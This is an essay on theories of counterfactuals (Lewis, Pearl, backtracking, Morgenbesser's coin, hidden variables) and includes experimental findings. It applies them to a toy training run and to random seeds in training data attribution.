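| If A and B were not both up, the light would be off | 22.0% | 36.6% | 41.4% |
| If A and B were not both up, the light would be on | 21.5% | 31.5% | 47.0% |

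"A or B is down" and "A and B are not both up" are true in the same situations, and in a pretest with both switches down, large majorities called each of them true. Yet people judged counterfactuals with these two antecedents very differently. The complexity of "not both up" can't explain most of the difference, because 85 per cent accepted the fourth sentence when the light was rewired to be on only if both switches were up.

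Lewis could answer Fine's example of Nixon's button by choosing different priorities, but this result is a problem for him whatever he counts as similar. In any world where the switches are not both up, A is down or B is down. So the closest such world must be one of the closest worlds where A is down, or one of the closest where B is down. If the first two sentences are true, the light is off in all of those worlds, and the fourth sentence must be true as well.

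No participant judged more than one of the five sentences, so the study doesn't show any one person breaking the rule. But if the groups were alike, at least 31 per cent of people would accept both of the first two sentences (66 + 65 − 100), whereas only 22 per cent accepted the fourth. The gap is probably much larger, since someone who accepts the sentence about A has good reason to accept the one about B.

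The results don't favour the causal theories above either. Briggs's rules give "A or B is down" and "not both up" the same truthmakers, including the intervention that puts both switches down. On these rules neither counterfactual is true, but participants mostly accepted the one with "or". Vandenburgh considers only minimal changes, and moving both switches isn't minimal when moving one is enough, so his theory makes the fourth sentence true.

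Ciardelli and colleagues propose dividing facts into a background, which we hold fixed, and a foreground, which may vary freely. The foreground contains the facts that help make the antecedent false, and whatever depends on them. For "A is down", the foreground contains only A's position and the light. For "not both up", it contains B's position too, so we must also consider the case where both switches are down and the light is on. They treat "A or B is down" as two separate suppositions, each with its own background.

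With a threshold of 0.2, the training run has the same pattern. Changing either label alone leaves a weight of at least 0.25, so if the first or the second label had been 0, the system would still have shown the behaviour. But if the labels had not both been 1, the system might not have shown it, because both labels might have been 0.

The encyclopedia entry warns that the effect may depend on exact wording. It also reports a 2024 experiment by McHugh and Klochowicz that found a similar result without using "or" or "not both". Two switches, A and B, could each be up, neutral or down, and the light was on if A was neutral and B was not down. In the actual situation, A was neutral and B was down. Participants accepted "if switch B were not down, the light would be on" much more readily than "if neither switch were down, the light would be on". On Lewis's analysis, both should be true, since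 A is still neutral in the closest worlds where B is not down.

### Likely and unlikely ways

Lassiter argues in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* that it is too strict to require the consequent to hold in every case the foreground allows. At a concert with 90,000 fans, it is obviously true that the place would still be crowded if not everyone had come. But each fan's attendance helps to make the antecedent false, so all 90,000 of these facts are in the foreground. One of the cases we must consider is then an empty stadium, which is not crowded, so the theory of Ciardelli and colleagues doesn't make the claim true.

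Lassiter instead weights each intervention by how likely its outcome was, given general knowledge of the causes involved. He supposes that a colonel fails to give an order to fire one time in a hundred, and that each of two riflemen fails to fire one time in ten when ordered. If they hadn't both fired, the prisoner would still have died with a probability of about 0.9, because two independent failures are unlikely. In the hallway example, we know nothing about who sets the switches, so the three ways for them not to both be up are equally likely. The light is off in two of the three, so the fourth sentence has a probability of 2/3. Lassiter suggests this may explain why so many people answered "indeterminate".

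That explanation is incomplete. On the same calculation, the fifth sentence gets only 1/3, yet participants accepted the two sentences equally often.

Lassiter's approach suits the way engineers talk about data. With a million labels, "if not all of them had been 1" normally suggests a few errors, not a million. The approach also shows that the answer depends on how likely the different possible sets of labels are. In the two-label run with a threshold of 0.4, suppose each label has an independent 1 per cent chance of an error that flips it. If the labels had not both been 1, the behaviour would have occurred with a probability of about 50 per cent, since one error is much likelier than two and only an error in the second label prevents the behaviour. If there was also a 10 per cent chance that the filter would be off, the figure falls to about 8 per cent, because a label of 0 would then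 most likely mean that the filter was off and both labels were 0.

### What a speaker suggests by "or"

Schwarz defends Lewis's analysis by arguing that simplification is an implicature, something a listener infers from a speaker's choice of words, rather than part of what these sentences mean. Someone who says only "if it had rained, the match would have been cancelled", when snow is also under discussion, suggests that snow would not have stopped it. A speaker who knows that either would have stopped the match can avoid that suggestion by saying "if it had rained or snowed", which is shorter than two separate sentences. Listeners learn to expect this, so they infer that rain would have stopped the match and that snow would have too.

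This explains why the inference sometimes disappears. "If Spain had joined the Allies or the Axis, it would have joined the Axis" is a sensible remark about the Second World War, but simplification would make it imply that if Spain had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Axis. Negation is also a problem for simplification as a rule of logic. Under that rule, someone who doubts that rain would have stopped the match must also doubt that "rain or snow" would have, even if they are sure that snow would. Schwarz finds that people don't reason this way. He adds that similar inferences occur with other sentences, such as "you may have tea or coffee", so a special theory of "if" would miss the general pattern.

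An implicature might also reconcile Lewis's analysis with the two-switches result. Schwarz suggests that an unspecific antecedent can imply something about each possibility prominent in the conversation. Half the participants had just judged the control sentence about both switches being down. They may have taken "not both up" to suggest that the light would be off in that case too, and rejected the sentence because the suggestion was false. But the same possibility was equally prominent for those who judged "A or B is down", and most of them ignored it. Schwarz's proposal can treat the two wordings differently because a sentence with "or" states its alternatives explicitly, but it is an open question whether that explains a gap of 47 percentage points.

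### Whether silence is a defect

A theory that does not cover "or" is incomplete as an account of what people mean. Seven in ten participants had no difficulty with "if A or B was down", and none of the extensions described here explains all the judgements. Lewis's analysis covers more sentences, but what it implied about the training run depended on which label the program read last.

Having to specify a supposition more fully is often useful to an engineer. If every way of making the supposition true gives the same result, she can report that result without choosing among them. Otherwise she can give the range of results, as Pearl suggests, or state a procedure. With a million training examples, she can't list every set that might have been missing, but she can specify deleting 1 per cent of the examples at random and training again, then report the share of such runs that show the behaviour.

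However, a causal model fails to give an answer for a vague supposition only when its variables distinguish the things the supposition could mean. Schwarz discusses an argument by the philosopher Alan Hájek that most ordinary counterfactuals are false because their antecedents leave something open. On this argument, "If Bob had wine, his medication would cause a severe reaction" is false if the wine might have been alcohol-free. A model with a single variable for whether Bob has wine would give an answer without representing the kind of wine. In the same way, an engineer could describe the second example with one variable, 1 for present and 0 for absent, and write an equation for the final weight. "If the second example had been absent" would then be an ordinary intervention in the model. The answer would be 0.5 or 0.25 depending on which kind of absence she had in mind when she wrote the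 equation, and a later reader could not tell from the model which kind that was.

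## Reasoning from a changed effect back to its causes

A supposition can specify a change without specifying what caused it. Suppose again that the first label in the training run had been 0. The final weight is 0.5 if we intervene on that label, but 0 if we backtrack to the filter. With a threshold of 0.2, the system still shows the behaviour in the first case but not in the second.

Someone who is about to edit the first label and train again needs the first answer, because it describes what the edit would do. The second answers the backtracking question of what the training history would have had to be for the first label to come out as 0.

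An ordinary intervention can't give the second answer, because it leaves the filter as it was. Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann point out in *Causal Explanation and Fact Mutability in Counterfactual Reasoning* that this makes a backtracking counterfactual equivalent to its own consequent. "If the first label had been 0, the filter would have been off" is then true only if the filter was actually off. The filter was on, so the sentence is false no matter how strongly the filter controls the label.

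Lewis's logic allows the second answer. Only his standard similarity ranking excludes it, and speakers can adopt a different one. Halpern and Pass (2025) use this freedom in *Causality Without Causal Models* to define actual causes in Lewis's framework with backtracking permitted. Gallow instead limits his theory to "causal counterfactuals", which hold fixed whatever the antecedent doesn't causally influence.

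### Keeping the laws and changing the context

In a deterministic model, the label can differ from its actual value only if an equation differs or the context does. Interventionists change the equation. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, work out the alternative, in which every equation stays and the exogenous variables take new values. Write u for the actual context and u* for the altered one. Their new ingredient is a backtracking conditional, P_B(u* | u), which gives the probability of each altered context for a given actual one. Multiplying it by the ordinary probability of the actual context gives a joint distribution:

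P_B(u*, u) = P(u) × P_B(u* | u)

The procedure has three steps, like Pearl's. First, we keep only the pairs (u, u*) in which u produces the facts we observed and u* makes the antecedent true, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. Second, we sum over u, which leaves a probability for each altered context u*. Third, we solve the original equations in those contexts.

In the original run, only the filter setting can vary, so if the first label had been 0, the filter must have been off. Now suppose a storage fault can also flip the first label. In the actual context, the filter was on and there was no fault. In the counterfactual context, the filter setting differs from the actual one with probability 0.2 and the fault status differs with probability 0.05, independently. The first label is 0 if exactly one of them differs. The probability that only the filter differs is 0.2 × 0.95 =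 0.19, and the probability that only the fault status differs is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. Given that the label is 0, the probability that the filter was off is therefore 0.19/0.23, or about 83 per cent, and the probability that the behaviour occurs is only 17 per cent. If we swap the 0.2 and the 0.05, the behaviour occurs with a probability of 83 per cent.

With continuous variables, a change in an effect can be traced back to changes in several causes at once. In an example from von Kügelgen and colleagues, Y is the sum of X and a background term, both actually 1, and we suppose that Y had been 3 instead of 2. If an intervention sets Y to 3, X stays at 1. If we backtrack instead, and X and the background term are equally easy to change, the most likely answer is that each would have been 1.5.

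In Vandenburgh's theory, which uses no probabilities, the filter and the fault are each a minimal way of making the label 0. The behaviour would occur with one but not the other, so in this theory neither "the behaviour would have occurred" nor "it would not have occurred" is true.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues offer backtracking as a complement to interventions. If a bank uses an algorithm to advise a rejected applicant to earn $5,000 more, the advice should account for how the extra income would affect her savings, which calls for an intervention. An applicant who wants to understand or contest the decision can ask what would most likely have been different about her if the bank had accepted her, which calls for backtracking. Woodward likewise holds that the two kinds of counterfactual have different truth conditions and that backtracking ones are for diagnosis.

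Backtracking is a poor guide to what causes what. Suppose there are no storage faults and the program copies the second label from the first instead of reading the filter. The labels are the same as before in every context, so every backtracking counterfactual is also the same, whichever backtracking conditional we choose. But if an engineer now sets the first label to 0, the second also becomes 0, and the final weight is 0 instead of 0.5. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that this equivalence of backtracking counterfactuals holds for any two models with the same solutions in every context. They also consider it useful in practice, because one can estimate backtracking counterfactuals without knowing all the equations. The philosopher Julian Reiss had noticed the same limitation in historians' counterfactuals, which he argues usually backtrack.

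Some suppositions violate the equations in every context, such as "if the first label had been 0 with the filter on" in the run without faults. Fisher backtracks where the laws allow it and otherwise makes as few interventions as possible. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest giving each variable an exogenous switch. When the switch is in its normal position, the variable's equation applies, and any other position fixes the variable's value. An intervention is then another change to the context, and the modeller has to decide how probable it is compared with a change to the filter. Pearl's account becomes an extreme case in which only the switch ever changes.

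### Whether distance brings similarity back

The equations don't determine the backtracking conditional, so it has to come from somewhere else. One option is to make an altered context less probable the further it is from the actual one:

P_B(u* | u) = exp(−d(u*, u)) / Z

Here d is a distance between contexts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The most probable value of the altered context is then the actual context, much as in Lewis's theory no world is closer to ours than our own. Lucas and Kemp's psychological model, in which each background condition either stays as it was or is drawn afresh, is another special case.

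*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) applies such distances to images. In its handwritten digits, thicker strokes tend to be brighter. If we ask how a digit would have looked with brighter strokes, an intervention brightens the strokes without changing their thickness, while the paper's method also thickens them. The method measures distance between the exogenous variables of a trained neural network, so the result depends partly on how that network encodes an image.

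The philosopher Eric Hiddleston had proposed a theory without probabilities of this kind in 2005, known as minimal networks. A counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in every minimal assignment of values. An assignment is minimal if, among those that make the antecedent true and that the causal laws permit, it preserves as many actual facts as possible, leaving aside facts causally downstream of the antecedent. The laws can involve chance, but they permit even improbable values, so only a probability of zero forces a change upstream.

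The answer Hiddleston's theory gives depends on whether the filter always determines the first label. If it does, a label of 0 requires the filter to have been off, and the behaviour doesn't occur. If the label has even a one in a billion chance of coming out wrong, the laws permit a label of 0 with the filter on. That assignment preserves more facts, so the behaviour does occur. Real computer memory has some chance of such an error, so the theory would give the same answer as an intervention for almost any real training run.

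In *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues use a less extreme cut-off. In their example, a bus brakes suddenly, and Tom falls and injures Jerry. An intervention that keeps Tom on his feet despite the sudden braking would create a case that probably appears nowhere in the data, so they would rather suppose that the bus slowed gradually. Their method looks for the smallest change to the antecedent variable and its observed causes that gives each a value that isn't too unusual given its own causes. If intervening on the antecedent alone meets this condition, the method doesn't backtrack.

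Suppose a storage fault flips the first label in 1 per cent of runs. The accounts then give these answers at a threshold of 0.2:

| Account | How the first label comes to be 0 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A constant replaces the label's equation | Occurs |
| Hiddleston | By a fault, because that preserves more facts | Occurs |
| Vandenburgh | By a fault or by the filter, and both count | No verdict |
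| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | By either, with probabilities the modeller chooses | Any probability from 0 to 1 |
| Hao and colleagues | By a fault if 1 per cent is common enough, and otherwise by the filter | Depends on the cut-off |

The measures also differ in what they count as a large change. Hiddleston counts the second label, because it is not downstream of the first. Hao and colleagues count only the first label and its causes, so turning the filter off is the same size of change whether it sets one other label or a million. For von Kügelgen and colleagues, the size of a change depends only on the exogenous variables.

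So similarity is still needed, although for less than in Lewis's theory. The equations still determine everything that follows from a given context, and similarity only determines which causes we suppose were different. Pearl could reply that a speaker can avoid the problem by naming the earlier change. "If the filter had been off" describes an ordinary intervention, and the model then implies that the behaviour wouldn't have occurred. But this doesn't help someone who is trying to find out which earlier change to suppose.

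Diagnosis can sometimes use known frequencies instead of distance. If an engineer finds a label of 0 in the log of another run and knows how often filters are off and how often storage fails, they can infer the likely cause by ordinary probability. Von Kügelgen and colleagues include this as the case where P_B(u* | u) is P(u*). This method doesn't use what happened in the actual run, so it describes a typical run with that label more than a variation on the actual one.

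Hao and colleagues use backtracking for a different reason, which is that models learned from data predict badly in situations unlike the data. In a simulation with three variables, they changed the second and predicted the third. The average error was 0.297 with plain interventions and 0.114 with their method. However, the two methods predict outcomes in different situations, and the comparison leaves out changes for which their method finds no natural scenario. The lower error shows that the backtracking question is easier to answer from the data. It doesn't help an engineer who needs to know what an intervention would do, and Hao and colleagues themselves say that interventions are better for learning the effects of specific actions.

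### When people backtrack

The psychologist Lance Rips tested Hiddleston's theory in 2010 with descriptions of simple machines. Grosu, Le and Ganea describe one of them in *Backwards counterfactuals and the closest possible world*. Its component C runs only if A and B both run, and all three are running. Rips asked whether A would have operated if C had not. The answer is yes on the interventionist account but no on Hiddleston's, because stopping A alone is as small a change as stopping B alone. About half of the participants said yes. Some of those who said yes may also have been backtracking, by supposing that only B had stopped.

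Dehghani and colleagues suspected that people backtrack to explain the antecedent. They told 58 students about balls that move one another and said that all the balls had moved. In one scenario, ball C moves 90 per cent of the time when A does and 10 per cent of the time when B does. The students rated whether A and B would have moved if C had not, from 0 (definitely no) to 10 (definitely yes). The average rating was 3.36 for A and 6.13 for B. An intervention on C would leave both A and B moving, so both ratings would be 10. The students seem to have imagined A not moving, since that better explained why C stayed still.

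In two other scenarios, A always moves C but only sometimes moves B.

| How often A moves B | If B had not moved, would C have moved? | If C had not moved, would B have moved? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 8.38 | 4.00 |
| 95% of the time | 7.04 | 3.68 |

The interventionist account again predicts 10 throughout. Hiddleston's theory does better because it predicts backtracking from C, which A always moves, but not from B. Dehghani and colleagues argue that the strength of a chancy link also matters because the first column falls from 8.38 to 7.04, though this evidence is weak (p = 0.10).

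People also undo some facts more readily than others. In a later experiment, 69 students considered someone who missed an A in an exam by getting the last two questions wrong, after changing one answer and keeping the other. Students gave an average score of 4.12 when asked whether the person would still have made the change if they had got an A, and 5.91 when asked whether the person would still have kept the other answer. Correcting either answer would have been enough for an A, but students preferred to undo the action rather than the inaction. A causal model treats the two answers alike, so it needs something extra to predict this preference. All these figures are averages, and a score near 5 could mean that most people were unsure, or that some were sure of one answer and others were sure of the opposite.

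Whether people backtrack also depends on the question. Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues found in 2013 that people are more likely to backtrack when explicitly asked about the causes of the supposed change, and that most don't when asked about its effects. This fits the two questions about the training run and Lewis's view that the context of a conversation determines which kind of similarity applies.

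Grosu and colleagues tested which changes people make when they do backtrack. They showed adults boxes that light up when the right blocks are on them, and analysed the answers of 36 who passed every check. In one case, a box needs two blocks to light up, and both are on it. Participants had to suppose the light was off and choose the likelier of two pictures, one with a single block removed and one with both removed. Across three kinds of box, they chose the smaller change 96.3 per cent of the time when reasoning from causes to effects, but only 56.5 per cent when reasoning from effects to causes.

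The backward figure combines two different results. When only one block could affect the light, the published confidence interval corresponds to 29 of 36 people choosing the smaller change. The intervals correspond to 15 of 36 for the box that needed both blocks and 17 of 36 for the box that needed either one. These last two results are no different from guessing. The researchers suggest that people may treat two similar causes as a unit, or may find it hard to keep both in mind. Every picture obeyed the rule of the box, so nobody could choose a broken light with both blocks still in place. The experiment therefore can't show how many people would have backtracked without being made to, but it counts against the general theory that people backtrack by making the fewest changes.

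### Telling an AI to suppose something false

An AI that takes instructions in ordinary language will face the same ambiguity. Researchers in AI safety have compared four ways it might obey an instruction to reason as if something were false. In their example, a journalist mentions while testifying that the defendant took part in a gang fight, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if the defendant hadn't.

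On a causal reading, the juror supposes there was no such fight and cuts the link between the fight and its causes, but still takes into account what the journalist and the judge said. The most likely explanation for what they said may now be a conspiracy to frame the defendant, in which case he is probably innocent. On an evidential reading, the juror treats the defendant's absence from the fight as something learned, and leaves every causal link in place. If the defendant has the tattoo of a gang whose members all took part, the juror must also explain the tattoo, perhaps by supposing that a stranger tattoos people in their sleep.

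The other two readings let the juror set aside some of what they know. On the closest-world reading, the juror imagines a world where the journalist never made the remark and the defendant has no tattoo, which again requires a measure of distance between worlds. This is hard for an old friend of the defendant who watched him plan the fight, because the friend would have to set aside too many memories. On the closest-model reading, the friend reasons as a juror who had never met the defendant would.

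Pearl's full procedure avoids the conspiracy. It uses the remark to infer the actual context, removes the fight, and then recomputes what the journalist would have said, which presumably wouldn't include a fight that never happened. But the defendant would still belong to the gang and have the tattoo, and it's unclear whether the judge wants the jury to disregard those too. That depends on the purpose of the judge's instruction, which was to make the trial fair. Similarly, an AI assessing the trained system as if the first label had been 0 needs to know whether the engineer plans to edit the label or suspects that the filter was off.

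## Chance and random seeds

Someone offers you a bet on heads while a fair coin is in the air. You decline, and the coin lands heads. It seems obvious that if you had taken the bet, you would have won. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser noticed that this judgement is puzzling if the coin is indeterministic, meaning that the laws of nature and the whole past leave open how it will land. If we change the past slightly and let events run forward again, the coin could land tails.

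*Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* gives a causal model of this case with one equation, Win = Bet × Heads. In the actual case, Bet is 0 and Heads is 1. Setting Bet to 1 leaves Heads at 1, so you win.

Lewis's analysis has more trouble with chance. Schwarz points out that the priorities Lewis used for Nixon's button apply only to deterministic worlds. If the laws involve chance, Nixon could press the button, the signal could fade in the wire, and every trace of the press could vanish, all without a miracle. That world would have no war, and its future would match ours perfectly. In a 1986 postscript, Lewis answered that such a remarkable coincidence makes a world less similar to ours, much as a miracle would. *A note on Lewis on counterfactual dependence in a chancy world* (1999) argues that this refinement fails even in the Nixon example.

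It certainly doesn't help with Morgenbesser's coin, since there is nothing remarkable about tails. Lewis's first three priorities don't favour heads either. The fourth gives approximate match "little or no" weight, and he left the wording open partly because of this coin. "Different cases come out differently, and I would like to know why", he wrote. Giving approximate match some weight might not be enough to favour heads. In *Morgenbesser's Coin*, Loewenstein describes a man who bets on tails and loses because the coin lands heads. If he had bet on heads and the coin had landed heads, the toss would have matched the actual one. If it had landed tails, he would have lost again, so the result of the bet would have matched instead.

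The usual repair is to count only matches in facts that the antecedent doesn't causally influence. The bet doesn't influence how the coin lands, but it does influence who wins, so only the match in the toss counts and the coin still lands heads. This is a problem for Lewis, who wanted to explain causation by counterfactuals, because the repair relies on causation to explain counterfactuals. Barker (1999), in *Counterfactuals, probabilistic counterfactuals and causation*, accepts that causation comes first in the explanation and takes a general notion of cause as primitive.

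### Whether the coin would still have landed heads

Some philosophers reject the judgement instead. Michael Slote, who first reported Morgenbesser's case, suggested replying that the coin might have come up differently if you had bet. Ahmed's *Out of the Closet* defends the ordinary judgement on the grounds that if one event makes no difference to another, the second would still have happened without the first. Loewenstein thinks this principle holds only under determinism. In ordinary life, most outcomes are close to certain given the details. For example, a basketball shot might have a 99.9 per cent chance of going in once it has left the player's hand. People rarely meet events like the coin toss, so they may be applying a rule to it that works elsewhere.

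Loewenstein also asks what would have happened if someone else had pressed the button that tosses the coin. The chance of heads would have been the same, as it would have been with a different bet. She sees no good reason to keep the result in one case and draw it again in the other.

Everyday regrets support the ordinary view. A goalkeeper has to dive before she can see where the striker will aim, and by luck dives the right way. The striker thinks he would have scored if he had aimed at the other side. Or suppose your rival wins a lottery at odds of a million to one. On Slote's view, your rival would almost certainly have lost if you had scratched your nose a moment earlier. Goodsell (2021), in *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin*, takes both examples from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington and admits that they favour Morgenbesser, but he sides with Slote because of a case with infinitely many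 coins.

In Goodsell's case, infinitely many isolated coins all land heads by coincidence. A set of coins is "mixed" if infinitely many of them land heads and infinitely many land tails. By Morgenbesser's reasoning, any given coin would still have landed heads if the other coins had been mixed. But one coin can't affect whether an infinite set is mixed, so "the other coins are mixed" is necessarily equivalent to "all the coins are mixed". If we may substitute equivalent antecedents, the given coin would also have landed heads if the whole set had been mixed. The same is true of every coin, so if the whole set had been mixed, all the coins would have landed heads, which contradicts the supposition that infinitely many landed tails.

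Goodsell concludes that we should withhold judgement about Morgenbesser's coin. One could instead give up substitution, as Briggs does for other reasons. The equivalence also fails for finitely many coins. A training program uses finitely many random numbers, so we can hold its random choices fixed without contradiction.

### Two labels in random order

Suppose the training run now has one example with label 1 and one with label 0, and the program shuffles them. The threshold is 0.4.

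| Order of labels | Final weight with step size 0.5 | Final weight with step size 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 0 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0, then 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The actual run used a step size of 0.5, and the logged order was 1, then 0. The weight ended at 0.25, so the system doesn't show the behaviour. With a step size of 0.6 and the same order, the weight would have ended at 0.24, and the system still wouldn't have shown the behaviour. If we shuffle again, the weight would have ended at 0.24 or 0.6, with equal probability.

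Pearl's three steps give the first answer. We infer the order from the log, change the step size and recompute. Even without the log, we could infer the order from a final weight of 0.25. If we had no evidence about the order, Pearl's method would give a probability of 50 per cent, but this would reflect only our ignorance, since the actual order would still determine a definite answer.

For Lewis, it matters when the shuffle happens. If the program shuffles the examples before the engineer chooses the step size, their order is part of the past that the closest worlds share. If a truly random device shuffles them after she has chosen, the case is like the coin. Without the causal repair, some of the closest worlds then have one order and some have the other. It is true that the behaviour would have had a 50 per cent chance of occurring, but neither "it would have occurred" nor "it would not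 have occurred" is true.

Lewis therefore gives up conditional excluded middle here, as he did for Bizet and Verdi. Stalnaker keeps it, and so does Pearl, because an acyclic model with a fixed context has a single solution after any intervention. Pearl and Stalnaker can say that the counterfactual has a 50 per cent probability of being true, while Lewis says that it is false and that a different counterfactual, about a 50 per cent chance, is true. An engineer who hasn't seen the log could bet the same way on either view. Once the engineer has read it, the two views differ, because the log settles Pearl's answer but doesn't change what a fresh shuffle would have produced.

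### Objections to hidden variables

Pearl's method needs hidden facts that determine the outcome in each case, but a model may supply only probabilities. Pearl then adds a response variable, which specifies what the effect would be for each setting of its causes. If the cause is a drug and the effect is recovery, this variable has four values: the patient recovers with or without the drug, only with it, only without it, or in neither case.

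In Pearl's drug trial, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. In the first case, someone who took the drug and recovered would certainly have recovered without it, while in the second they certainly would not have. Pearl assumes there is a fact about which case, or which mixture of the two, is real.

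The statistician Philip Dawid objected in 2000 that nothing justifies this assumption. Beckers (2025) sets out the dispute in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*. If a response variable stands for real attributes of a patient, anyone who measured them could predict exactly how the patient would respond to either treatment. Dawid and Vanessa Didelez call this a very strong assumption of determinism. If the variable is only a mathematical device, the counterfactual describes the device and not the patient. Dawid thinks that counterfactuals are meaningless where the response variable could not stand for any real attributes.

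Beckers agrees that such attributes don't always exist, even in a deterministic world. Suppose X can be 1, 2 or 3, no finer description of the situation exists, and Y always equals X. We describe X only by a variable Z, which is 1 if X is 1 and otherwise 0. When Z is 0, Y may be 2 or 3, so to restore determinism while keeping Z, we need another variable W to determine which value Y takes. Beckers requires that every combination of values be possible, so W must also be able to take two values when Z is 1. But then X = 1 would divide into two situations, which contradicts the assumption that no finer description exists. Pearl could reply that we should have used X instead of Z. Beckers answers that this doesn't help without an independent test for good variables.

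Unlike Dawid, Beckers keeps counterfactuals. In his semantics, a variable keeps its actual value if its causes keep theirs. If its causes change, we draw its value again from the probabilities given their new values, independently of what actually happened. So the patient who took the drug and recovered would have had a 50 per cent chance of recovering without it. In general, if a fraction q of untreated patients recovers, the chance that this patient would not have recovered without the drug is 1 − q.

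The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil argue for the same independence with a game of Russian roulette. A player spins the cylinder and fires either a six-chamber gun or a seven-chamber gun, and each gun holds one bullet. On their view, a player who died with the six-chamber gun would have had a 6/7 chance of surviving with the seven-chamber gun.

In 2024, Sainyam Galhotra and Halpern reached the same semantics by assuming that the equations giving a variable's value under different settings of its causes are independent. Beckers proves that their probabilities agree with his for all counterfactuals, including combinations of several. His own earlier semantics agrees with theirs only on single counterfactuals and some common combinations. For an untreated patient who didn't recover, it gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the combination "with the drug, this patient would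 have recovered, and with the drug, this patient would not have recovered". The new semantics gives this contradiction a probability of 0. Even Dawid suggested the independence assumption in his 2000 paper, for models that include every relevant cause.

On Beckers's semantics, Morgenbesser's coin stays heads, because the bet is not one of its causes. The drug trial is harder because the recovery rate is 50 per cent with or without the drug, so a graph with no arrow from drug to recovery fits the results as well as a graph with one. The patient who recovered would certainly have recovered without the drug if there is no arrow, but would have had a 50 per cent chance if there is one. Loewenstein's question about who presses the button raises the same problem. We need something other than the probabilities to determine whether the drug is a cause.

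If the causal model of the training run gives the order its own variable, the order keeps its value when the step size changes, because the step size doesn't influence it, and the final weight is 0.24. If the model contains only the step size and the final weight, a new step size means a new draw. Beckers requires a model to include every relevant cause, which seems to favour including the order. But he also says that people usually treat the random number generator behind a language model's answers as an implementation detail to ignore. That is reasonable when studying how the system tends to answer, but not when investigating a particular run.

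### Keeping some of the past luck

There is also a position between keeping every hidden fact and drawing them all again. In the psychological model of Lucas and Kemp, in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, a stability parameter s, between 0 and 1, controls how much carries over. Write U for the actual value of an exogenous variable and U′ for its value in the imagined case:

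P(U′ | U) = s × δ(U) + (1 − s) × P(U′)

Here δ(U) puts all the probability on the actual value. So the variable keeps its actual value with probability s, and otherwise we draw it afresh from its usual distribution. If s is 1 and we treat the supposition as an intervention, we get Pearl's account. If s is 0, what actually happened has no influence.

In their example, someone cooks bacon on 90 per cent of occasions, and the smoke sets off an alarm 90 per cent of the time. Today both happened. With s at 0.5, if someone had disabled the alarm, the probability of bacon would have been 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95 per cent. If the alarm had been silent without being disabled, the probability would have been 49 per cent, because the absence of bacon would explain the silence well.

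In their experiments, a value of 0.53 best fitted people's judgements. Applied to the shuffle, it gives a probability of 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.5, or 76.5 per cent, that the order stays the same, which leaves a 23.5 per cent chance of the behaviour with a step size of 0.6. No actual rerun has this chance, since the program either reuses the order or shuffles again. The figure may describe how people imagine such cases, but an engineer who knows which rerun she means should use 0 per cent if the order is reused and 50 per cent if it is reshuffled.

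### What a seed preserves

Most training programs calculate their "random" numbers from a seed by a fixed rule, so the hidden variable exists and an engineer can look it up. Dawid's objection therefore has little force against a model of the code. But using the same seed doesn't always keep the training examples in the same order.

Suppose there are four examples, a, b, c and d. To choose the next one, the program takes a random number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the number of examples left, and rounds up to get a position in the remaining list. If the seed produces 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7, the order is c, b, d, a. If d is deleted and the seed stays the same, the first number gives position 2 of 3 instead of position 3 of 4, and the order becomes b, a, c. Removing d from the original order would have left c, b, a.

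Both answers come from correct causal models. If the seed is exogenous and the program's shuffling rule is one of the equations, deleting d changes the order of the remaining examples, but if the order is exogenous, they stay in the same order. The first model describes what the program would have done, and the second isolates what d contributed. In a large dataset the new order may have little in common with the old one, so rerunning with the same seed can be like rerunning with a different one.

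The engineer can keep the order by leaving d in its place and multiplying its contribution to each update by 0, just as the variable K switched off the second example earlier. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) uses a gradual version of this, reducing one example's weight in every update without changing the batches, the groups of examples that the program processes together. Changing the step size doesn't affect the order, because the program still needs the same random numbers in the same places.

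### One run or many

Early experiments with language models showed that changing the random seed can greatly change a model's behaviour while barely changing its test score. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen reported in 2020 that they had trained 100 copies of the language model BERT on the same task, changing only the seed. Every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. But on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. BERT is tiny by current standards, so a recent model might vary by a different amount.

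Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the variation between training runs as part of what training data attribution should predict. Each run draws a model from a distribution of possible models, and removing a training example changes that distribution. One can measure the change by the difference in average or variance, or by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

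The choice of measure can change which example looks important. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the researchers predicted which examples they could remove to make a measurement vary less, and retraining confirmed the prediction. They made such predictions partly with influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing data without retraining. The networks were small enough to retrain many times.

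The effect of one example is often tiny compared with the variation between runs. Suppose a system shows some behaviour in 50 per cent of runs with an example and 49 per cent without it. With independent seeds, it takes about 20,000 runs of each kind before the difference is twice its standard error. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this variation explains some apparent failures of attribution methods. A method may predict the new distribution of results well and still fail to match a single retrained model. Using matched random choices in both kinds of run can reduce the number of runs needed, if the choices still have similar effects after the change.

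A distribution can also hide effects on individual runs. In the earlier case of two shuffled examples and a step size of 0.5, if the engineers had swapped the examples' labels but kept the same order, a run that ended at 0.25 would have ended at 0.5, and vice versa. Every run would have changed in whether it showed the behaviour, but half of all runs would still have shown it. The average and variance would have been the same, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions would have been zero.

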